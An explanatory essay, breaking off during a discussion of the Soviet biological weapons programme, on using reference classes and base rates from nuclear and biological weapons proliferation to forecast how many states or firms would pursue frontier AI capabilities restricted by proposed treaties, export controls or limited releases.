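# Reference classes for forecasting how many actors would pursue restricted frontier AI capabilities

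## What is being counted, and what is a reference class?

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to a new case to inform a forecast about it. The frequency of an outcome within the class is its base rate. For example, an insurer pricing a motor policy for a nineteen-year-old knows little about the applicant's temperament, so it starts from how often nineteen-year-old drivers have crashed.

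Governments and companies already restrict access to some AI systems. Several researchers have proposed going much further, with an international limit on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI systems at a given date. Anyone who designs such a restriction has to guess how many states, companies or groups would try to get around it. There has never been a worldwide limit on AI, so there is no record of how actors behave under one. But there are records of how actors responded to restrictions on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, commercial spyware and heritable genome editing (changes to human embryos that pass to later generations), and those actors are the candidates for a reference class.

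### The outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out the reasoning behind the method in 1979. They found that people making predictions attend closely to the case in front of them and give too little weight to the spread of results in similar cases. A forecast uses the inside view if it is built from the details of the case, and the outside view if it is built from the record of similar cases.

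*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) retells Kahneman's example of a team writing a curriculum for a new high-school subject in Israel. The members' estimates of the time they still needed ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert to recall comparable teams at the same stage. He said that about 40 percent of them had given up, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum. The expert had known about the other teams when he made his first estimate, but he used that knowledge only when someone asked about them.

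Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large construction projects, turned this into a three-step procedure. The forecaster finds a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, works out the distribution of results in that class, and places the new project within the distribution. The British Department for Transport adopted the procedure in 2004. Its class for roads held 172 completed projects, of which 80% had overrun their budgets by 32% or less, so a planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget adds 32% to the estimate. For rail the figure is 57%. The engineering firm Ove Arup applied the rail figure to a planned tram line in Edinburgh in October 2004. The promoter had added 25% to the base cost of £255 million to allow for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup added 57% instead and got £400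 million, without having to predict what would go wrong in Edinburgh.

Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view can miss results more extreme than any in the record, and that a reference class is harder to choose for an unfamiliar technology. Both problems apply to restricted AI. The data are also more limited, since the department had 172 roads, while the nuclear record covers only a few dozen states, many of which watched and influenced one another.

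### The reference class problem

Philosophers have argued about how to choose a reference class since the nineteenth century. The English logician John Venn pointed out in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that anything has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes, each of which may have a different base rate. Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are long-run frequencies, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This advice doesn't determine which class to use when two classes overlap and there are statistics for each class but not for the overlap. Reichenbach thought that no formal rule could settle such a case and that the only option was to gather more information about the overlap.

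An imaginary state has an advanced computing industry, a defence treaty with a nuclear-armed ally and a violent border dispute. In this invented example, 25% of all states able to attempt some earlier restricted weapon did attempt it, compared with 10% of those with such an ally and 50% of those in such a dispute. The imaginary state belongs to all three classes. A forecaster could narrow the class to states that had the industry, the ally and the dispute together, but there may have been only two of them, or none, and two cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

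In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argued that replacing Reichenbach's theory of probability with another, such as the theory that a probability is a degree of belief, does not remove this problem. Versions of all the main rival theories have it too, and the versions that avoid it leave unclear why probabilities should guide anyone's actions. He thinks part of the problem is resolved once we accept that every probability is relative to a condition. "The probability that a state makes an attempt, given that it has an ally" and "the probability that a state makes an attempt, given that it has a border dispute" are two different quantities, so 10% and 50% do not contradict each other. Hájek grants that this does not answer the practical question. A forecaster with one imaginary state and three rates still has to decide which rate to act on, or how to combine them.

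### The number to forecast

The count is the number of actors that pursue a restricted capability within a stated period. A restricted capability is one that a law, treaty, export control or its developer's own decision keeps from some actors that might want it. Pursuit means a sustained effort, with dedicated resources, to obtain the capability. It is more than considering the capability and less than acquiring it. A defence ministry that commissions a study of whether it could secretly train a forbidden model is considering it. If the ministry then hires engineers, sets a budget and buys chips through front companies, it is pursuing the model. It has acquired the capability when the model runs and can do what the restriction was meant to prevent. The count depends on which stage is used. More states have had officials discuss building a nuclear bomb than have worked on one for years, and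 fewer still have built one.

Pursuit is the most useful of the three to forecast. Many governments consider pursuing a capability but decide against it, which poses little risk to anyone. Acquisition depends heavily on how well inspectors and intelligence services do their work, and a forecaster will usually want to estimate that separately.

The estimate itself is a multiplication:

N = C × q

C is the number of capable actors, meaning states, companies or groups with the money, skills and access to make a serious attempt within the period. The attempt share, q, is the fraction of them that pursue the capability in that period. With twenty capable actors and an attempt share of 25%, N = 5. This is an average, and if each of the twenty decides separately, the actual count falls between two and eight about 93% of the time.

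The attempt share, q, must refer to a specific period. If 25% of actors start within ten years, at a steady rate, then about 13% start within five, and the expected count for those five years is below three. Both q and C must also use the same definition of "capable". A forecaster who counts every state with a decent computer science department in C must use a much lower q than one who counts only states with large data centres. Multiplying a q from a study with a strict definition by a C based on a loose one produces an inflated, meaningless count.

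### Who is restricted, and by what

AI restrictions include treaties or laws, export controls on chips, and developers' decisions to limit who may use a model. These keep different things from different people, so C must be defined separately for each.

No treaty limiting frontier AI is in force, but two groups have worked out in detail what one might contain. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It aims to delay AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, for decades if need be. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic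 steps in training a model) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, and sixteen of those cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft would also ban research that would advance general AI or weaken verification. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research.

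Those thresholds affect the count. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. That is four times the proposed limit, so every company that has already trained a model of that size would start out as a capable actor if it kept access to the chips. Breaches of the agreement should be counted separately from pursuits of superintelligence, because a university that hid twenty chips in a basement would break the chip limit without making any serious attempt at superintelligence.

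The other proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026 as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes its US–China deal. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate nearly all the existing ones (the plan allows for 1.5% staying hidden) and move them into data centres that each side can audit. Companies keep training models there, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together. Other countries later accept the same rules in return for access to the AI systems, data centres on their own territory and a share of the wealth. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) adds that each country would regulate its own companies and could check on the others. C moves with the ceiling, so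 an actor too weak to break one year's limit may be able to match it a few years later, but by then the limit will have risen.

No government has adopted either plan. Scher and colleagues write that the political will does not yet exist, and according to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A puts the chance that it or something like it happens at 5–20%. Both plans would restrict everyone, including the strongest powers, so the possible pursuers are companies inside the member states, governments outside the agreement, and member governments that run a covert project, meaning an AI development effort hidden from the authorities or treaty partners entitled to know of it.

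A state might also withdraw from a treaty before training a model that the treaty forbids. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that any such treaty let members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. A state that trained the model after withdrawing this way would not have violated the treaty, but it should still count as a pursuer because its model would be just as dangerous.

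Chinese companies may lawfully train the best models they can, but US export controls limit which chips American firms may sell them. In written testimony to a US House committee in 2026, Kyle Chan said that these controls and limited capital were holding Chinese developers back. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Who is restricted can change quickly. The Biden administration wrote a rule, described by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), that would have capped exports of advanced chips to most of the world, and the Trump administration repealed it in May 2025. That December, President Trump announced that American firms could sell high-end chips to China if the government received 25% of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), a brief from a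 Washington think tank critical of the decision. A count of attempts to evade the controls therefore needs a date, because a purchase that would have required smuggling in November 2025 might need only a licence the following year.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes aiming chip controls at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. There are more of these than there are AI powers, but most have little money or skill, so far fewer would count as capable.

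A developer's limited release excludes nearly everyone. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the first half of 2026, to selected organisations, shutting out everyone else, including ordinary customers, criminals, foreign intelligence services and rival developers. Those excluded could obtain the restricted capabilities in two ways. They could gain access to the existing model by stealing its weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) or by breaking into the account of an organisation that has access. They could also build an equivalent model, which for a rival company is ordinary business and breaks no rule. A forecast has to state which of these it covers, because a competent group of hackers could do the first, while perhaps only a handful of firms could do the second.

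### From attempts to a success

The count matters because one success may be enough to defeat the restriction. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 10%, that chance is 41% for five attempts and 81% for sixteen. A restriction that stops nine in ten attempts therefore looks tolerable or close to hopeless depending on the number of attempts, which policy documents seldom state.

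Independence is a strong assumption and probably false for AI. Several covert projects might all depend on the same published training method, or on the same guess about how much computing capacity a dangerous model needs. If the guess is wrong, all of them fail. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the task is hard and each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and a 50% chance that it is easier and each attempt has an 18% chance. The average is still 10%, but the attempts now tend to succeed or fail together. The table gives both calculations for 20 capable actors.

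| Attempt share | Attempts | At least one success, if independent | At least one success, if difficulty is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 19% | 18% |
| 25% | 5 | 41% | 36% |
| 50% | 10 | 65% | 52% |
| 80% | 16 | 81% | 62% |

In the extreme case, where all attempts succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 10% however many there are. Dependence can also raise the chance above what independent attempts would give. If five projects compete for only enough smuggled chips for one, and each has a 10% chance of being the one that succeeds, the chance that one succeeds is 50%. Attempts can also change p for each other. If one project is exposed, inspections may follow that ruin the others, and a project that succeeds may sell what it has to those still trying.

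Actors' decisions to try, like their results, are not independent of one another. States arm because their rivals do, and a company that sees a competitor cheat without penalty has a reason to do the same. Suppose there is a 50% chance that none of the twenty capable actors tries and a 50% chance that half of them do. The expected number of attempts is still five, but the actual number would be either zero or ten. With p at 10%, the chance of at least one success is 33%.

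## How many states sought nuclear weapons, out of how many that could?

Nuclear weapons are the best documented case for estimating what share of capable actors pursue a restricted technology, because states have been deciding whether to build them since about 1940 and historians have had decades to study those decisions. Scholars have identified both the states that pursued the bomb and the states that could have, although they disagree about which states belong in each group.

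### Counting the pursuers

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, compiled a chronology of every state's nuclear weapons decisions. Thirty-one countries had at least explored a weapons programme, of which seventeen had launched one and ten had acquired weapons they could deliver to a target. The ten are today's nine nuclear-armed states and South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal.

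The figure seventeen comes from the website of Harvard's Belfer Center, which published Bleek's paper jointly with the Middlebury Institute. Gudbergsdottir, in a news story for Middlebury, gave sixteen and attributed her figures to the paper's introduction. A notice from Middlebury's nonproliferation centre also has sixteen, and it reprints the text that Belfer posted on 2 June 2017. Belfer therefore probably posted sixteen at first and corrected it later, which makes seventeen the better figure. Using sixteen instead would change the shares below by at most about three percentage points.

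Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024) uses Bleek's chronology and sorts countries into three categories. A country is considering nuclear weapons if its leaders explore whether acquiring them is possible and desirable, or if it builds up nuclear capabilities without a dedicated weapons programme. It is pursuing them if it has an active programme to acquire weapons or to become able to build them on short notice. It possesses them once it has a nuclear explosive that it can deliver, whether or not it has tested one. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine do not count as possessors, because they never had operational control of the Soviet weapons left on their soil. The pursuing category is close to pursuit as defined earlier, but it also includes states that wanted only the ability to build a bomb on short notice.

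Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, count 21 states with weapons programmes, four more than Bleek. They date a programme from the year in which a state's highest decision-maker authorised it. Where a government has never admitted to a programme, they use the year in which its nuclear activities visibly increased. This second rule is much looser, because it can count steps that a purely civilian programme could also take. They date Iraq's programme from 1973, when it began negotiating to buy French reactors, and Iran's from 1974, when it set up an atomic energy organisation and signed a fuel contract with the United States.

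The authorisation rule also has odd results. Indira Gandhi cancelled India's explosives project in 1966, but a group of scientists at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre kept working on it without permission until 1971. Jo and Gartzke record no programme for those years. They also leave out Argentina's first attempt, which took place in 1951 and 1952 and ended with the arrest of a physicist named Richter, because they could not tell whether the government had started a weapons programme or Richter was showing off.

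A third dataset, from Singh and Way's *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), divides the path to a weapon into exploring, pursuing and acquiring. Researchers at PNNL, an American government laboratory, used these categories as ground truth to test their own forecasting model. Singh and Way's data begin in 1945, so they exclude the wartime projects of Germany and Japan, which Jo and Gartzke include. Unlike Jo and Gartzke, Singh and Way also count Libya as a pursuer.

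Omitting Libya is hard to defend because its illicit programme is now well known. Other cases are less clear-cut. Jo and Gartzke exclude Australia because it took part in a British project rather than running its own, and Egypt because it never obtained the large reactors it needed to make plutonium. Ariel Levite, whose 2002 list they discuss, put Egypt among the states that "tried but gave up", along with Austria, Canada, Indonesia, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland. Under Bleek's scheme, most of these states would at best count as considering nuclear weapons. Levite's list is useful mainly for showing how much the numerator grows when "tried" includes serious consideration.

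The disputes matter less for an overall frequency than they seem to. In the online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2022) compared 199 American intelligence judgements from 1957 to 1966 with what states went on to do, and found that about 78% were correct by Singh and Way's coding of pursuit and 75% by Bleek's.

### Counting the states that could

The broadest denominator is every state. Jo and Gartzke's data cover 192 states between 1938 and 2002, so the seventeen that Bleek counts as having pursued nuclear weapons are 9%. Many of the 192 never had a reactor or the engineers to run one, so a forecaster can learn nothing from their restraint about how capable actors behave.

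In 1984 Stephen Meyer listed what a crude bomb programme needs, including uranium deposits, steel, nitric acid, electricity and nuclear engineers, and found 34 states that could supply it. Richard Stoll later assumed that uranium had been available to every country since 1970 and dropped the requirement for domestic deposits, which helped push the number into the high 40s. Jo and Gartzke kept seven yes-or-no indicators, including whether a country makes fertiliser, whether it makes vehicles and radios, and whether it has three years' experience of running a reactor. These indicators are easy enough to meet that Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela had the highest possible score in 2001, although none could make the fuel for a bomb.

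Making that fuel is the hardest step. It takes either an enrichment plant, which concentrates the type of uranium that sustains an explosive chain reaction, or a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Sixty-nine countries have built a research reactor, which is usually a precondition for either plant, but only 31 built an enrichment or reprocessing plant between 1939 and 2012. (Bleek's total of 31 countries that explored a weapons programme is a different group, and the match is a coincidence.)

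The table divides the same two counts of pursuers by each of these denominators. This assumes that every pursuer belongs to the group counted in the denominator, which may not be quite true of the smaller groups.

| States that "could" | Number | Share, with Bleek's 17 | Share, with Jo and Gartzke's 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states, 1938–2002 | 192 | 9% | 11% |
| Built a research reactor | 69 | 25% | 30% |
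| Had the industry, uranium not required (Stoll) | about 48 | 35% | 44% |
| Had the industry and uranium (Meyer) | 34 | 50% | 62% |
| Built an enrichment or reprocessing plant | 31 | 55% | 68% |

Using Bleek's count of seventeen states that sought nuclear weapons, the share of capable states that tried ranges from 9% to 55%, a sixfold difference that depends on which states count as capable. Using Jo and Gartzke's count instead raises each figure by only about a quarter. Scholars have argued a great deal about whether to count Egypt or Libya as having sought nuclear weapons, but a forecaster who wants a better estimate of q should focus on which states were capable of seeking them.

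The bottom row defines capability by the hardest technical step, which makes it partly circular. Of the 31 states with such plants, 22 built them at least in part for military purposes, and 21 built at least one in secret. Most of those plants existed because a government had already decided to seek a bomb or the option of one. The denominator leaves out states that could have built a plant but decided not to, so 55% overstates how often capable states tried. The top row understates it. A figure between 25% and 50% is easier to defend, but for 20 capable states even that range means anywhere from five to ten expected attempts.

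*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that states with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons than states without them, even though these programmes provide reactors, fuel and trained staff. Miller argues that such programmes also create political obstacles to a bomb. Suppliers can cut off a country that depends on foreign reactors and fuel. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the share of capable actors who make an attempt rises as capability spreads. That share may even fall if the technology makes actors dependent on whoever sells it.

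### From a share to a yearly rate

All the shares in the table accumulate over more than sixty years. A treaty planner who wants to know what will happen in the next ten needs a rate:

h = programme starts ÷ state-years at risk

A state-year at risk is one year in which one state had no programme and so could have started one. If the rate of starts per state-year at risk, h, stays constant, the chance that a state starts a programme within T years is 1 − exp(−hT). When h is 0.5% a year, the chance of a start within ten years is 4.9%.

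Jo and Gartzke's dates allow a rough calculation for the periods before and after 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature. The treaty let the five states that had already tested weapons keep them, and its other members promised not to acquire any. States started weapons programs twelve times before 1968: Britain and Germany in 1941, the United States in 1942, the Soviet Union and Japan in 1943, Sweden in 1946, Yugoslavia in 1953, France in 1954, Israel in 1955, China in 1956, India in 1964 and Taiwan in 1967. They did so another twelve times after 1968: South Africa and South Korea in 1971, Pakistan and India (again) in 1972, Iraq in 1973, Iran in 1974, Argentina in 1976, Brazil in 1978, Romania in 1981, North Korea and Yugoslavia (again) in 1982, and Iran (again) in 1984.

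The data contain 8,278 state-years. The number of states grew from about 65 in 1938 to 130 in 1968 and 190 in 2002, so roughly 2,550 of those state-years fall before 1968 and 5,730 from 1968 on. Excluding the years in which a state already had a programme leaves about 2,400 in the earlier period and 5,300 in the later one.

| Period | Starts | State-years at risk | Rate per year (h) | Chance of a start within 10 years |
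|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1938–1967 | 12 | 2,400 | 0.50% | 4.9% |
| 1968–2002 | 12 | 5,300 | 0.23% | 2.2% |
| of which 1968–1984 | 12 | 2,300 | 0.52% | 5.1% |
| of which 1985–2002 | 0 | 3,000 | below about 0.1% | below about 1% |

The first two rows suggest that the rate halved once the treaty existed. The last two rows show that this is misleading. For the first seventeen years after 1968 states started programmes at almost exactly the old rate, and then they stopped. At the earlier rate there would have been about fifteen starts between 1985 and 2002. Jo and Gartzke record none. (The "below" figures are the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no starts at all.)

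The dates of secret programmes are uncertain, and the codebook dates Yugoslavia's first one to both 1948 and 1953. A few of the starts from the early 1980s may belong in the last period. Syria, whose reactor Israel bombed in 2007, would add another start at the end of that period or just after it, and recent programmes are the most likely to have gone unnoticed. But the gap between twelve and none is too large for two or three corrections to close.

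These rates are for all states, so they are far too low for capable ones. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said in 2004 that about 40 countries could build a bomb. If 40 states were capable throughout, including every state that started a programme, the state-years at risk from 1968 to 1984 fall to about 490, h rises to 2.4%, and the chance of a start within ten years becomes 22%. For 1985 to 2002, the same assumption gives an upper limit of about 6%. Multiplying a rate for all states by a count of capable ones would therefore understate the number of attempts by a factor of four or more.

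The formula also treats starts as independent, but they were not. Eight of the twelve later starts fell between 1971 and 1978, and six of those eight came from pairs of rivals: India and Pakistan, Iraq and Iran, Argentina and Brazil. The data therefore contain fewer independent observations than starts.

### Why states stopped starting

Part of the fall would have happened even if no state's interest had changed, because states that badly want a weapon tend to start early and then no longer count among those that could start. In an invented example, 20 eager states each have a 5% chance of starting in any year, and 100 others have no interest at all. The rate among states that have not yet started is 0.83% a year at first. Forty years later, about three of the eager states have yet to start and the rate is 0.13%, although no state has changed its mind or signed a treaty. By 1984, Jo and Gartzke's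 21 pursuers had all started at least once, and the remaining states were, as a group, less interested.

But depletion on this scale would probably have reduced the number of new programs gradually, whereas there was a burst of starts in the 1970s and then none. Changes in what states wanted and in the downsides of pursuing it must explain some of that pattern.

Rivalry is the clearest reason for starting a nuclear weapons programme. Jo and Gartzke describe how Brazil expanded its nuclear infrastructure in response to Argentina's programme, and how its military branches ran secret "parallel programs" outside international inspection. Both countries renounced nuclear weapons in a joint declaration on 28 November 1990, which left each with less need for a bomb.

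An ally's security guarantee can substitute for nuclear weapons. In South Korea, President Park ordered officials to explore nuclear weapons in 1971, and in 1972 his government agreed to buy a reprocessing plant from France. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, after the United States had guaranteed its protection. In their 2014 introduction to a set of studies in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Gartzke and Kroenig list the finding that security guarantees reduce recipients' incentive to build their own weapons. Carl Robichaud writes in the magazine Asterisk that a state that wanted either superpower's protection had to give up its nuclear ambitions in return. A guarantee therefore works partly as a threat, since the patron can withdraw it from an ally caught seeking nuclear weapons.

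Security guarantees do not always stop states from seeking nuclear weapons. France began its programme in 1954 as a member of NATO, and Britain kept its own weapons inside the alliance. The effect of guarantees is also hard to measure. Great powers tend to give them to states in danger, which have the most reason to want a bomb, so a simple comparison of allies with non-allies will tend to make guarantees look weaker than they are.

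Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions have a poor reputation because people study only the countries under sanctions and miss the states that the threat of sanctions deterred. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that made this threat credible. Governments that depended on American trade or protection could see that they risked losing it, so they didn't start a weapons programme. The governments that went ahead had little to lose, and sanctions then failed to stop them. Miller's statistical analysis of 1950 to 2000 supports this account, and the timing of the laws fits the rates above better than the timing of the treaty does.

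For restrictions in general, the argument implies that a penalty may have most of its effect before anyone has broken a rule. It also implies that the penalty will do little to deter actors who are already isolated, so the share of dependent states that make an attempt is a poor guide to the share of pariah states that will.

Exporting countries also tightened supply in the same years. India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device in 1974. According to Asterisk, exporting countries responded by listing items they would sell only under IAEA inspection and forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on guidelines for sensitive exports. Robichaud thinks these controls, the guarantees and the threat of sanctions or force reinforced one another, and that a growing norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered more than any of them. The norm's effect is the hardest to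 test, because the evidence for it is mostly the restraint it is supposed to explain.

### How much did the treaty do?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first, and Robichaud compares it in its early years to a white picket fence. France and China stayed out, as did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, several of which had active weapons programmes. The treaty started with 46 members, had 91 by 1975 and now has 191 signatories.

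*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the treaty's supporters think it works. Inspections and reporting give members information about each other's capabilities and intentions, which makes cheating riskier. Domestic politics can also help hold a government to its commitment. No country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, and only North Korea has withdrawn.

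That record shows success at stopping states from acquiring weapons. The obvious way to test whether the treaty also reduced attempts is to compare members with non-members. States that had already ratified it started five of the twelve programmes begun between 1968 and 1984 (Iraq, Romania, Yugoslavia, and Iran twice). Members accounted for somewhat more than half of the state-years at risk in that period, so they started programmes at roughly half the rate of non-members. With five starts by members and seven by non-members, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

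Even a much larger sample could suffer from selection bias, because governments choose whether to sign the treaty. A state with no interest in nuclear weapons gives up nothing by joining, whereas one that wants them has a strong reason to stay out, as India and Pakistan did. Members would therefore start fewer programmes than non-members even if the treaty had no effect.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this selection problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used the treaties each state had joined to estimate how readily it accepts international commitments in general, and adjusted for this when comparing NPT members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, a difference that should have disappeared if the NPT merely attracted states that readily join treaties.

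This is better evidence than the simple comparison, but much of the objection remains, because a state's general willingness to join treaties is different from its desire for nuclear weapons. A government that joins few international agreements may still have decided privately, years before it signed this one, that nuclear weapons were not worth having. The method can't distinguish that government from one that the treaty restrained.

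CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that earlier quantitative studies, thirteen of which Fuhrmann and Lupu had tabulated, reached different results. It raises the possibility that the treaty's effect is "fundamentally unidentified", meaning that the data are consistent with both a treaty that worked and one that did nothing, and no analysis can show which is true. This is a reasonable concern, because nearly every state is now a member, the few outsiders are unusual, and sanctions laws and export controls arrived while membership was growing. The treaty may also have reassured states that never joined by binding their neighbours, in which case comparing members with non-members understates its effect.

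Between 1968 and 2010, the treaty's members were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons when there had been more violations in recent years. Governments may keep their promise only as long as others seem to be keeping theirs, though a general rise in tension could produce both the violations and the new programmes. The wider nonproliferation regime seems to discourage states without a programme from starting one, but to make states that already have one less likely to give it up. The treaty's offer of help with peaceful nuclear technology may be counterproductive, since one of the studies that Gartzke and Kroenig introduced found that the IAEA's technical assistance raises the probability of proliferation.

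On balance the treaty probably reduced the number of attempts, but nobody has isolated its effect. The rate fell from about 0.5% a year to less than 0.1% through the combined effect of the treaty, the guarantees, the sanctions, the export controls and the shrinking number of states that wanted a bomb. A forecaster who applies the later rate to a new restriction assumes that all of these conditions will be present again. In the nuclear case, the low rate did not appear until about seventeen years after the treaty opened for signature.

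## How many states sought biological weapons, chemical weapons and spyware?

Few states started nuclear programmes after 1984, perhaps because a bomb is so hard to build. Biological and chemical weapons are a useful comparison, because many more states have the laboratories and factories to make at least a crude version. Commercial spyware differs from both in that most governments can afford it and may lawfully use it, although exporting governments control its sale.

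States that sought these capabilities are harder to count than states that sought nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapons programme needs reactors or enrichment plants, but a biological weapons programme can fit inside a vaccine institute. Much of the evidence is therefore one government's accusations against another, and the totals depend largely on which accusations a researcher accepts.

### Three counts of biological programmes

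Carus (2017), in *A Century of Biological-Weapons Programs (1915-2015)*, sorted 44 states by the strength of the evidence that they had a biological-weapons programme. Twenty-three had, probably had or possibly had one, three considered one but did not pursue it, and eighteen never had one. Presumably those eighteen are listed because they were once accused, which would mean that about 40% of the suspected states never had a programme. Few programmes ran at the same time, and the number active went from none in 1920 to possibly eight in 1990.

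The total of 23 includes three grades of evidence, and "possibly had" is a weak one. In *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?* (2014), Horowitz and Narang used the same scheme as the nuclear datasets, recording each state as uninterested, pursuing or possessing in each year from 1945 to 2000. They did not grade their evidence. Sixteen states pursued biological weapons and eleven possessed them. Six states are in both groups, so there are 21 in total.

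*The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, a doctoral dissertation from Amsterdam (Poor Toulabi, 2021), traced those entries to their sources. The main or only evidence for Bulgaria, Cuba, Laos and Vietnam was a table in a 1993 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. That office had copied the names from earlier publications and warned readers not to treat the list as authoritative. Horowitz and Narang noted that some of their entries relied on this table and could be coded the other way, but kept them in their statistical tests. Without those four states, the count is 17.

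Poor Toulabi then recounted the states for 1946 to 2010 under a stricter rule, including a state only if it decided to start an offensive programme or there is evidence that it was running one. Eleven states qualify: Canada, Egypt, France, Iraq, Israel, North Korea, Rhodesia, South Africa, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Poor Toulabi could not settle China's status. The recount leaves out nine of Horowitz and Narang's states and adds Canada and Israel. It also omits Germany and Japan because it starts after the Second World War. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group in Washington, says that at least 12 countries have had programmes, which is close to the strict figure.

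Libya's case is a good reason to prefer the strict count. Western governments suspected it of a biological programme for years, but when Libya opened its weapons sites after 2003, British and American experts found that there had never been one. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* lists defectors' allegations against Cuba and notes its advanced biotechnology industry, which is evidence of little more than ability. Egypt's case is less clear. President Sadat reportedly alluded to a biological capability in 1970, and the United States alleged that Egypt had a stockpile by 1972. Horowitz and Narang accept the stockpile, while Poor Toulabi accepts only that Egypt has been pursuing one since 1958.

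A strict rule can undercount, because it excludes any programme that left no public evidence. Eleven is therefore best treated as a minimum and 23 as a generous upper figure. These are 6% and 12% of the 187 countries in Horowitz and Narang's data.

Most of these programmes were also tiny. Iraq's employed about 100 people, and South Africa's two main laboratories had around 160 technical staff, few of whom knew about the military side. According to *A Short History of Biological Warfare* (Carus 2017), most of the known programmes could spread their agents only by crude means. Rhodesia's white-minority government, for example, put poison in food and clothing intended for guerrillas. Only the United States and the Soviet Union built programmes that were meant to kill on the scale of nuclear weapons and could have done so. A forecaster counting states that sought a mass-casualty biological weapon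 should therefore start from two, not eleven. For any restricted technology with a weak version and a strong one, counting everyone who sought either will overstate interest in the strong one.

### Programmes before and after the ban

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It bans all members, including those that already had biological weapons, from developing, producing or stockpiling them. The convention has 189 parties, according to the encyclopedia entry *Biological Weapons Convention*. It has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a protocol to add verification, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the effort collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would miss some cheaters and expose American biodefence and drug companies.

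By Poor Toulabi's dates, four of the eleven states stopped before the ban took effect in March 1975: the United Kingdom in 1956, France in 1967, Canada in 1969 and the United States in 1972. The other seven all had a programme at some point after that, but only three were treaty members at the time: the Soviet Union, South Africa and North Korea (which joined in 1987). Israel never signed. Egypt signed but did not ratify, Iraq signed but did not ratify until 1991, and Rhodesia lacked the international recognition needed to join. Counting all seven as cheats would therefore give the wrong base rate for treaty members.

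Five of the eleven started between 1946 and 1974: France and Israel in 1948, Egypt in 1958, North Korea in 1964 and Iraq in 1974. After the ban, Rhodesia started in 1976, South Africa in 1981 and Iraq, for a second time, in 1985. That makes eight starts in roughly 4,500 state-years, or a little under 0.2% a year. Jo and Gartzke's nuclear data give more than twice that rate for about the same period, even though biological weapons are easier to make.

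Poor Toulabi's data show no state starting to pursue biological weapons after 1985, much as the nuclear data show no starts after 1984. Poor Toulabi finds no state that gave up a programme as a direct result of the Biological Weapons Convention, but thinks the convention may have discouraged others from starting one. In a statistical test, members were about a fifth as likely as non-members to begin pursuing biological weapons. As with the nuclear treaty, some of that gap must exist because states with no interest in the weapons are more likely to join, and the estimate is fragile because so few states began pursuing them.

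### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had the largest biological weapons programme in history, despite having promised not to have one. It had open-air test sites from at least the 1930s, and Poor Toulabi dates its possession of biological weapons from 1935. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention and became one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents.

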